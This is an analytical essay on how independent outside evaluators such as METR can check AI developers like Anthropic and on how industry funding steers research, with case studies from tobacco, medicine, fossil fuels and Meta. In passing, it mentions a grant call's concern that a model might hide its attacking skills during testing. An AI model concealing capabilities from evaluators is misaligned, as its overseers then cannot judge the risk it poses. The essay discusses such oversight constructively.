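The public evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. The undisclosed evidence might settle the matter for some experts, though METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations. This makes secrecy more harmful, because a second group of experts might have interpreted that evidence differently.

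In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that discussion of outside auditors was running ahead of the science, because companies do not yet make standard claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Accountants can certify a company's profits without publishing every invoice because there are established rules for calculating profit. There are no comparable rules for deciding how much AI has accelerated a laboratory, so METR's conclusion depends much more on its judgement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

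Even so, METR gave the public important information that Anthropic had not. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

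METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could hide much of the evidence, but it did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion less reassuring than Anthropic's.

Anthropic could make future redactions less damaging by letting a second evaluator see the hidden evidence and publish a separate judgement. It could also agree to release most of that evidence after a year or so, when competitors would probably gain much less from it.

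### Whether access that Anthropic can withdraw is a check

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because the law requires banks to accept supervision, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges argued that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they are too difficult. Gyges wanted Anthropic to sign a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

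Gyges also objected to METR's social and financial ties to people connected with Anthropic, and to its small size. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. The November assessment supports the point about size. It took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, which is enough to investigate one question in some depth but far too little to follow everything a frontier developer does.

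Published terms are the best reply to the argument about revocable access, because they make a withdrawal visible. Anthropic has told the public that METR's team is inside the company and will publish its results. If Anthropic removed the team after a critical report, customers, investors and legislators would notice and could ask why. This is a large improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, which a company could leave without the public knowing. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the new arrangement, so could not account for it.

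But Anthropic might still decide that a visible withdrawal, with a few weeks of bad publicity, was better than a very damaging report. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but it could replace METR with a less demanding organisation and still keep that pledge. It already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

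Anthropic could also make access less useful without ending it, for example by answering questions slowly or inviting METR to fewer meetings. METR can report redactions, but a gradual loss of cooperation would be harder to prove and might involve details it has to keep confidential.

Gyges is right that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor, because it can't order Anthropic to do anything. But METR can inform people who have power over the company, and the November findings show that this has some value even after heavy redaction. Anthropic could answer much of the remaining objection by guaranteeing access for, say, two years and letting an independent arbitrator decide whether the company had good cause to end it sooner. Anthropic is not known to have agreed to such a term.

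## How calls for proposals steer what gets studied

The right to publish only helps once someone has studied a question. Calls for proposals affect research earlier than contracts do, because researchers read them while still deciding what to work on.

### Redirection, selection and neglect

A developer's call for proposals can change what a field studies in three ways. Some researchers may change topic to win the money (redirection). The developer may also choose people who already work on its topics, who can then hire more staff and publish more (selection). Topics that no company funds may gradually lose people and prestige (neglect).

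Outsiders can easily confuse funding researchers who already work on a topic, drawing researchers from other topics, and causing other topics to be neglected. Suppose a field has 100 research groups, of which 20 study how to oversee AI systems and five study how AI companies behave. A developer then pays for ten projects on oversight. The winners might all come from the 20 oversight groups, or half of them might have switched from other topics. Either way, outsiders see ten company-funded papers on oversight. Neglect would show up only years later, if students followed the jobs and the five groups studying companies shrank to three. This could happen even if none of those five groups had ever applied for the developer's money.

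A funder can reduce redirection by letting applicants choose their own topics, and reduce selection by letting someone else decide which proposals to fund. Neither change does much about neglect, because fixing that usually requires money from another source.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on how calls for proposals redirect research comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls with money set aside for particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined 453 of these calls, which typically offered $2 million to $3 million.

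Myers used software to compare each call's objectives with scientists' earlier papers. The software rates two texts as similar when both often use the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how a scientist's decision to apply depended on this similarity, the money available and the number of likely competitors.

Scientists strongly preferred to stay close to their earlier work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Money mattered much less, and getting a scientist to shift by one standard deviation of similarity took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

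One standard deviation is a small move. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a very similar project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be roughly one standard deviation further away. The fourfold figure is for expected funding, which depends on both the chance of winning and the size of the award, so a call could achieve the same effect by doubling each.

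These numbers probably overstate the cost of redirecting AI researchers. A single piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who tests models through an API can start on a new topic by writing new prompts. NIH staff also told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those areas for good reasons, and would need less persuading to take up a fashionable subject. But expertise takes time to build in any field, and an interpretability researcher can't quickly become an expert on corporate lobbying.

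If the pattern holds even roughly, a $1,000 grant of credits will rarely change what an established professor studies. Newcomers are much easier to steer because they have less earlier work to abandon, and both OpenAI's Fast Grants and Anthropic's fellowship sought them out. Because switching topics is hard, those newcomers might then stay on the same topics for years after the company's money runs out.

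Redirection may wear off among established scientists. The American Council on Science and Health, summarising the earlier version of Myers's paper, reports that many winners returned to their previous interests when the award ended. This is a second-hand account of a draft, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### Evidence from other fields

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a review of 36 studies on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen of the studies compared the topics of industry-sponsored research with those of other research, and showed that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities they can sell. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) gives examples from the review. Drug and device makers fund research on products that could earn a lot, and food companies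 often fund studies of single nutrients instead of whole diets, which helps them market manufactured foods as healthy.

These comparisons show that sponsorship and topic are correlated, but they can't show whether sponsors changed what researchers studied or funded researchers who were already interested in those topics. A nutritionist with a grant from a food company may have always wanted to study the nutrient the grant covers.

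Seven other studies in the review used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These documents are better evidence of intent, and they show companies promoting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. For instance, tobacco companies moved money from research on the health effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020).

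The last ten studies asked researchers about their experiences. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should help shape research agendas, and their opinions tended to vary with whether they accepted industry money.

Research can serve a sponsor's interests without containing errors. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies paying for studies that may be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees a "safe" result. In one set of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Even if every exercise study were correct, a reader of the whole set would get a misleading idea of why people become obese.

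Public funders also steer research, and their records help show how much. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023) classified 26,510 European and American health projects in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*. The European Union's collaborative programme sets topics in its calls. In its 2008–2014 projects, basic biomedical research had a similar share to several other kinds of research. In the next period, that share fell below 5%, while the share for health management and policy rose to more than a third. The mix of grants from the European Research Council, which sets no topics, hardly changed, with basic research above 80% in both periods.

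Papers from the topic-setting programme changed less than the project descriptions did, and basic research remained central to the papers. Some scientists may have described their work in the call's terms and then carried on much as before. If AI researchers do the same, counting the topics of funded proposals will exaggerate a developer's influence.

Neglect of a topic is harder to document. In *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) analysed 95,415 articles published in 30 leading medical and biological journals between 1999 and 2018. About 40% of the most frequent terms came from molecular biology, and only 1% concerned the microbes and carriers behind recent epidemics. Large drug companies were among the organisations that published most often in these journals. Testoni and colleagues suggest that a university with company ties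 may pass the company's priorities on to partner universities without such ties. Their data fit that explanation, but journals' editorial preferences or the scientific success of molecular biology could have produced much the same pattern.

### Data that would tell the effects apart

To measure how much a call changes what researchers study, an analyst would need every application, including the rejected ones, and the papers each applicant wrote before and afterwards. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should be alike in most ways except the money. If only the winners shifted towards the call's topics in their later papers, the grant probably caused the shift.

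To detect selection, an analyst could take proposals that reviewers rated equally sound and check whether those closest to the company's priorities won funding more often. Detecting neglect requires records for the whole field over perhaps a decade, such as the topics of doctoral theses and the specialties named in job advertisements.

A funder could also run an experiment. In *Experimentation at NIH*, Myers (2023) argues that the agency should run experiments on its own funding. OpenAI, for example, could take a random list of universities, send half of them a call that names company conduct as a topic and the other half one that doesn't, and compare the applications.

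*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a cheaper experiment using imaginary grants. Researchers were each shown a grant of random size and length and picked the two most important changes it would let them make, such as taking more risks or pursuing projects less related to their current work. The design of a grant seemed to affect who would pursue it more than what they would do with it. This suggests a selection effect, though people may respond differently to real money.

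No developer is known to have published data of this kind. The entries to OpenAI's mental health call alone would be enough for a useful study.

### The topics in eight calls

The table shows the main topics in eight calls backed by AI developers. "Partly" means a topic comes up only as part of another. "Company conduct" covers how developers make decisions, keep their safety promises and lobby governments. "Limits on development" covers research into whether and how to slow or stop building more powerful models.

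| Call | Oversight and interpretability | Misuse in biology or cybersecurity | Agents | User wellbeing | Economic effects | Company conduct | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Fund, second round, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI mental health grants, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
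| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI policy grants, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic economic research fund, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thinking Machines grants, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI teen development grants, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of the coding required judgement. OpenAI lists "high-severity misuse domains" for its fellowship without naming biology or cybersecurity, but they are the obvious candidates. Five of the eight calls are OpenAI's, so the table reflects that company more than the industry. The table omits the Alignment Project because a UK government institute wrote its priorities.

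Oversight and misuse each appear in three calls. Agents, user wellbeing and economic effects each appear in two, though counting other programmes would raise these totals. For instance, Google DeepMind's joint call is entirely about agents, and Anthropic has offered grants on wellbeing. No call lists company conduct or limits on development among its main topics.

Most of the calls don't formally exclude the missing topics. OpenAI invited "many other research directions" for the Fast Grants, OpenAI (2025) presented its mental health topics as examples, and Thinking Machines Lab describes its list as "non-exhaustive on purpose". But a researcher who wants to study whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises has to guess whether applying is worth the effort. If most researchers decide it isn't, OpenAI may never have to reject such a proposal.

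### The case for steering

Developers often learn about problems before anyone else because they build the models and see how people use them. There is some evidence that companies are ahead in machine learning generally. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) analysed almost 11,000 papers from three leading conferences and found that companies published on fashionable topics about two years before universities did. However, the study identified those topics by searching for words such as "adversarial", and taking up a popular method early doesn't show that companies notice dangers early. Universities may also have taken up the topics partly because companies had made them fashionable.

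The calls themselves support the argument better. Thinking Machines Lab asks whether further training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems without improving its ability to attack them, and outlines an experiment that would measure both. It also warns that a model might appear to lack attacking skills when it has only suppressed them or is hiding them during the test. A company that releases open-weight models is well placed to know that this question matters, and a newcomer could save months by starting from it.

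Shared priorities could also prevent waste. If every group develops its own test for biological misuse, nobody can compare the results, and other dangers may go without a test. Targeted calls may also attract strong researchers. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued targeted NIH grants, which might more than offset the extra cost of steering research.

The calls give less support to the argument about waste. The NIH can look for gaps across a huge portfolio of its own grants, most of which began as scientists' ideas. Each developer mainly sees its own programme, and none is known to publish an overview of what the others fund. OpenAI scores proposals about teenagers partly on whether they add to existing evidence, which should reduce duplication on that subject. But it also prefers work that complements its own research, and such work could fill gaps in the company's knowledge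 before it fills gaps in public knowledge.

### The case against

The main worry is that companies won't fund research that could slow them down or embarrass them. Researchers have made the same complaint about alcohol companies. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* quotes one as saying that the industry "fails to address many key research and policy questions", though this is only an opinion.

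None of these programmes clearly invites research on company conduct, such as how often developers postpone a release because their safety staff object, or whether their lobbying matches their public statements. The calls also don't request research on limits to AI development, such as how governments could verify an agreement to stop training larger models, although this would be as technical as much of the work they do request.

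Developers do fund some research that could produce inconvenient results for them. The AI Safety Fund has paid for tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. If a test shows that it could, the model's developer may have to add safeguards or delay a release. Thinking Machines Lab is taking a similar risk. If a grantee proved that no safeguard could survive further training, governments would have a strong reason to restrict the kind of model the company releases.

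OpenAI's policy grants let applicants argue that the company is wrong, but applicants are still responding to a list of problems and solutions that OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the grants as a way to help others test and challenge the ideas in a policy paper the company published in April 2026. The application page, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), calls those ideas "a starting point for discussion". The range of think tanks OpenAI chose suggests that some will disagree with it.

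Developers may also have a legitimate reason to leave their own conduct out of their calls for proposals. Many readers wouldn't trust a study of OpenAI's promises if OpenAI had paid for it, and a critical researcher might not want the money. The gap does the most harm if other funders leave out the same topics. Those funders can afford to cover them, since developers' direct support is only a few percent of what Coefficient Giving has committed.

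Work on one topic can sometimes help another. Myers (2024) reports in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that about half of the patents resulting from extra NIH money are for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Better interpretability could likewise help people who study misuse, but it is unlikely to reveal much about lobbying.

The eight calls therefore support a narrower version of the objection. Developers pay for research into what is wrong with their models, including some research whose findings would be damaging to the companies. They rarely ask outsiders to study whether the companies can be trusted to build those models, or whether anyone should build them at all.

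### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish more about their calls. Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's co-authors, wants disclosure rules to cover a company's role in shaping research questions as well as its payments. A developer could report how many applications it received on each topic and how many it funded, which would make selection by topic much easier to detect. This would take a few days of staff time and some care to avoid identifying unsuccessful applicants.

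A company can leave the topic open and invite any sound proposal on AI risk. This should redirect researchers less, but it makes proposals harder to compare and gives up the benefit of what the company knows. It may not help neglected subjects much either, because scientists tend to propose more of what they already do. A company can also fund people instead of projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) recommends this as a way to encourage riskier work. It leaves researchers free to change direction, but newcomers without a track record would find it harder to compete.

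A government institute, like the one in the Alignment Project, is more likely than a company to choose ideas that, in OpenAI's words, "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap" (Business Today, 2026). But outside panels have their own biases. The Institute for Progress cites studies showing that reviewers penalise innovative ideas and that researchers spend up to 44% of their time on grant applications and reports. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* suggests funding the proposals that reviewers disagree about most. This could fund important but unpopular ideas, but it would also fund some bad ones.

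A funder can have reviewers reject the unsound proposals, then choose the winners from the rest by lottery. This prevents the funder from quietly passing over a good proposal at the last stage because it might be embarrassing. However, an outstanding proposal has no better chance than one that barely passed. Lotteries also do little for topics that attract few applicants. If five of 100 sound proposals were about company conduct and the funder drew 20 winners, there would be about a one in three chance that none of the five won.

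Reserving money for a missing topic is the only one of these remedies that guarantees some work on it. If OpenAI had reserved 10% of the $24.5 million it has promised for outside safety research, the $2.45 million would have paid for about four projects at the Alignment Project's average award. An independent administrator would have to choose the projects, and the company would have to commit the money for several years. Researchers might exaggerate problems to win money reserved for work critical of developers, so the administrator should reserve it for a question instead, such as whether developers keep their safety promises, and pay the same whatever the answer.

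A charity with little of its wealth in AI shares could run such a fund more credibly than a developer could. Some projects would still need developers' cooperation, because internal emails and release decisions are not public. But researchers can study lobbying records, published safety policies and court documents without permission, so the charity could start by funding that work.

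## What happened when other industries funded research on their own products

Sponsors can influence what researchers conclude as well as what they study. Outsiders can't yet measure this well in AI safety, because most funding programmes are new and companies keep internal records private. But tobacco, drug and energy companies have paid for research on their own products for decades. Researchers who compared that work with independent studies have often found a funding effect, in which sponsored studies reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do.

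### How tobacco lawyers chose research

In the early 1950s, scientists linked smoking to lung cancer and Americans began buying fewer cigarettes. Cigarette makers responded in 1954 by setting up a research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with the people protecting public health. By 1986 the council claimed to have given more than $130 million for independent research, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

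The council had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, who reviewed many of the proposals. But some projects bypassed the board, according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. From 1966, the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions directly. The council spent at least $14.6 million on these "special projects" between 1972 and 1991, and lawyers also helped design the research and publicise the results.

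When the US government later sued the companies for racketeering, the Department of Justice (2003) described in its proposed findings how each company approved the lawyers' recommendations. The filing was only one side's case, but the companies' own documents support much of it. In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that the special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. Involving lawyers also helped the companies keep research out of court, because they could claim that documents were confidential legal advice.

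*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis based partly on leaked documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. Law firms paid for studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets might affect health, which drew attention away from cigarettes. Ordinary grants from the industry's research council probably produced much good science, but these also benefited the companies. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, for example, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

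Three cigarette makers founded a similar body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4 million to projects reviewed by its directors, who were tobacco executives. About 70% of the projects the scientists reviewed were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two thirds of those the executives reviewed were about second-hand smoke. The executives therefore mostly controlled research on the subject that mattered most to their companies, and the scientific board gave the centre credibility. An expert panel is a weak safeguard if the sponsor can fund sensitive projects by another route.

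One study funded by the centre concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean even with moderate smoking. Witnesses cited it to argue against smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee later found altered and fabricated data in the study.

In another case, tobacco companies paid for a study in Japan to challenge influential evidence that second-hand smoke was associated with lung cancer. A law firm managed the project, but the published paper disclosed only that tobacco companies had given financial support, and its sole author was an industry consultant. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, didn't know about the paper until years later. Someone outside the companies could check it only because Yano still had the data. He reported that the paper had left out results that didn't support its argument.

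### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published the best-known measurement of how tobacco industry funding affects research conclusions. Of the 106 review articles they collected on the health effects of passive smoking, 39 (37%) concluded that it was not harmful. Authors with tobacco industry ties had written 29 of those 39.

Authors with industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless in 29 of their 31 reviews (94%), compared with 10 of 75 (13%) for other authors. Once Barnes and Bero had accounted for industry ties, they found no association between an article's conclusion and its quality, topic, year or whether it had been peer reviewed.

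Going by the percentages, authors with ties were about seven times as likely as those without to find no harm, a very large difference given that both groups were reviewing much the same evidence. Bero describes the difference as about 90-fold, but this is a ratio of odds, which makes the gap look larger than it is to most readers.

The comparison can't show how many authors changed their minds because of the money. Companies were looking for sympathetic scientists, so some of the 31 reviews probably came from people who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. This matters less to a legislator than to a historian, because paying sceptics to write more reviews also makes a scientific question look more open than it is.

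Tobacco industry funding is still associated with large differences in the findings of more recent research. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those funded by the tobacco industry. Some of this gap may come from differences in what the studies tested, since a test for toxic chemicals in vapour is more likely to find "potential harm" than a comparison with ordinary cigarettes.

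Governments eventually shut down the industry's research bodies. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved them and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, the 2006 judge found that lawyers had "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". Between the settlement and the ruling, Philip Morris started a new external research programme organised much like the indoor air centre. Three of the programme's six advisory board members had been affiliated with the centre.

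### The size of the effect in medicine

Drug research is probably a better guide to ordinary sponsored research, because many medicines do a lot of good and regulators check how companies test them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who funded them.

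Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. This gap is far smaller than the one in the passive smoking reviews, but it could easily affect which drug a doctor prescribes.

Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of those patients. They did better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. But their written conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies.

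A company can get favourable results from well-run trials by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, measuring the outcome most likely to improve, or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Its results may also be more favourable simply because it pays for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising. Lundh and colleagues could not fully separate these causes, so the 27% cannot be attributed entirely to bias.

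People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a new model is safer than its predecessor. The evaluator could do every calculation correctly and still make the new model look safer by choosing old attacks that the developer has already defended against. A reader who checked only for errors would miss the problem.

### Oil and gas money at universities

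Fossil fuel companies fund many university centres that write about energy policy. In Australia, they support 24 research centres at 19 universities, according to The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities*. Various gas companies fund one of these, the University of Queensland's Centre for Natural Gas. In the United States, centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford have received particularly large donations. Legislators cite such centres' reports, most of which don't go through academic peer review.

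Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, tested whether university energy centres' funding was associated with what they wrote. They collected 1,168,194 sentences mentioning energy sources, mostly to compare reports from 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. A program called VADER scored each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Centres that relied heavily on fossil fuel money wrote about natural gas as positively as gas industry associations did. Centres that relied on it less were more positive about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas.

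Jason Bordoff, who heads the Columbia centre, and his colleague Geoffrey Heal dispute this result in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it rates "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as very positive. They asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia centre, and it rated 24% as positive, compared with VADER's 68%. About a third of the extracts weren't sentences. The second most positive of them was a jumble of footnotes about Chinese gas imports.

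These are serious faults, but they don't by themselves explain why the centres differed. If VADER exaggerated how positive every centre was, the gap between them could still be real. The ChatGPT test covered only Columbia's sentences, so it can't show whether the gap would disappear.

The objection about comparison groups is stronger. Columbia's centre studies energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the less dependent centres focus on climate change. A report on what happened to Europe after it lost Russian gas will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions. Bordoff and Heal also note that the less dependent centres were more favourable to oil, even though most of the sponsors earn far more from oil than from gas. The study is therefore weak evidence that donations changed what anyone wrote. Companies may instead have preferred to fund centres that already studied gas.

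Its finding about disclosure is more secure. Only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres published between 2009 and 2020 explicitly acknowledged their funding. Almond and colleagues also found that many centres gave no information about their funders. Readers of most reports would have had to look into the funding themselves to judge whether it mattered.

Columbia's centre now has a page listing its partners. According to *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), companies' contributions are gifts for general use, and the centre clearly labels its rare sponsored projects. Columbia University (2026) reports that some students and faculty have asked it to stop accepting any research money from fossil fuel companies.

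### Technology companies and AI researchers

Technology companies fund a large share of academic computer scientists. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined all tenured and tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched published CVs and personal websites for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also made a broader count that included past jobs at the companies and support during graduate study.

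| Faculty | Funded directly | Not funded directly | Unknown | Any financial tie | No tie | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 125 | 23 | 119 |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 75 | 10 | 50 |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 16 |

In the AI ethics group, 97% had some tie to a large technology company, but that figure leaves out 16 people whose history the researchers couldn't establish. If none of them had a tie, the share would be 65%. The reported share with direct funding is 58%, but the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

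These counts are also not evidence that companies especially favour people who write about ethics. Among AI faculty in general, 58% of those with known funding had received it directly, the same share as in the ethics group. Companies may simply fund a lot of AI research. The count treats a small award from years ago the same as a large current grant. The four universities are among the richest in the field, so the figures would probably differ elsewhere.

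*The Grey Hoodie Project* argues that technology companies can influence researchers without intending to, when the researchers need money from people with a different view of what counts as an ethical problem. The paper says it can't prove that they intend to influence anyone, and it doesn't measure whether funded researchers reach more favorable conclusions about the companies. Its argument is plausible, but a list of researchers' ties to companies can't show how often such influence happens.

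Disclosure in AI was poor by medicine's standards at the time. Hagendorff and Meding analysed almost 11,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Of the purely academic papers, 15% to 20% acknowledged a company, but only three papers in the whole sample contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Some acknowledgements may have been trivial, such as thanks to a colleague at Google, but readers can't tell without a statement.

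Newer evidence suggests that companies have become more involved in research. Aitken and colleagues found that 44% of the language technology papers in their 2022 sample had at least one industry author, up from 24% in 2019–2021. Code was released for 94% of papers written only by university researchers, compared with 75% of papers with an industry author. Other researchers can't easily check a result without the code. Much of the industry involvement may be ordinary collaboration, and a company's name on a paper at least shows readers the link.

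No known study has measured the funding effect in AI safety as Lundh and colleagues did in medicine. To do so, researchers could collect evaluations of the same models, record who paid for each, and ask experts who don't know the funders to rate how reassuring the conclusions are. There may not yet be enough evaluations of the same question for this to work well.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

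Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. The project's rules were much stricter than those of most company collaborations, which makes it a useful test of good intentions. Meta covered the costs, but the academics took no money from the company. They published their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could object only on narrow grounds, such as user privacy or its legal obligations.

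In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for about three months instead of in the order Meta's algorithm chose. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. Meta presented the first results, published in July 2023, as further evidence that its platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. A three-month experiment can't rule out an effect that builds up over many years.

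The project had also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe and report on its independence. He judged the research trustworthy but did not want other companies and universities to copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". Meta's staff controlled the raw data and understood the company's systems far better than the academics did. Wagner warned that outside researchers "don't know what they don't know", and that companies have little incentive to tell them.

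In 2024, another group of researchers, led by Chhandak Bagchi, reported that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. These changes temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news that users saw, so the experiment may have compared the time-ordered feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The comparison was still valid for those months, but its results may apply less well to Facebook under normal conditions.

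Frontier developers control access in much the same way. METR's team at Anthropic is probably in a stronger position than Meta's academics, but even that team may not know which records to ask for.

### The Health Effects Institute

Joint funding by an industry and its regulator can produce research that both accept. The Health Effects Institute, founded in the United States in 1980, gets its core funding in roughly equal parts from the Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle and engine makers. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, was the first chair of its independent board.

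One committee of scientists at the institute decides what to fund and oversees the work. A second committee, which had no part in choosing the project, reviews the final report and writes a commentary that appears alongside it. The institute publishes the results of all the research it funds, whether they suit the EPA, the manufacturers or neither. This makes it hard for a sponsor to suppress a finding and lets researchers publish even if they disagree with the reviewers.

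Its best-known test came after the EPA proposed strict limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other pollutants small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The limits relied heavily on two studies. One had followed about 8,000 people in six cities and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The other used American Cancer Society data on more than 500,000 people. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

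The institute arranged for an independent team led by Daniel Krewski to examine the data in confidence. In 2000 the team reported that the records were generally accurate and that the main results held up. Its estimate for the six cities was 28%, slightly higher than the original. The team also analysed the data in many other ways and found complications, such as a smaller effect among better-educated people and an association between deaths and sulphur dioxide. Vehicle makers had helped fund this work, and its results supported regulating pollution from vehicles.

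The institute's work is open to criticism. The reanalysis appeared three years after the EPA issued its limits and didn't end the political fight. Republicans in Congress were still demanding the data more than a decade later. The institute's caution can also help its industrial sponsors. In 1999 one of its panels concluded that studies of railway workers were not good enough to calculate how much lung cancer diesel exhaust causes at everyday levels, though California had already used such data to regulate diesel. In 2015 another panel judged newer studies good enough. The 1999 panel may well have been right about the evidence, but manufacturers usually gain time when experts insist on more certainty.

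AI has no close equivalent. The Alignment Project combines public and company money under a government institute, but it mainly funds new research and has no standing power to re-examine a disputed finding using a company's confidential data. A body with that power could have helped when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November 2026. It would also need developers to hand over the evidence, and they would be more likely to do so if a regulator could assume that withheld evidence was unfavorable to them.

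### How well the comparison fits AI

AI most resembles these industries in that a few companies sponsor the research and control the data. *The Grey Hoodie Project* says that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so researchers have to accept a conflict of interest to do it. Medical researchers can buy a drug once it is on the market and test it in patients, but researchers who buy access to an AI model still can't see its training data, and the company may change the product during the study.

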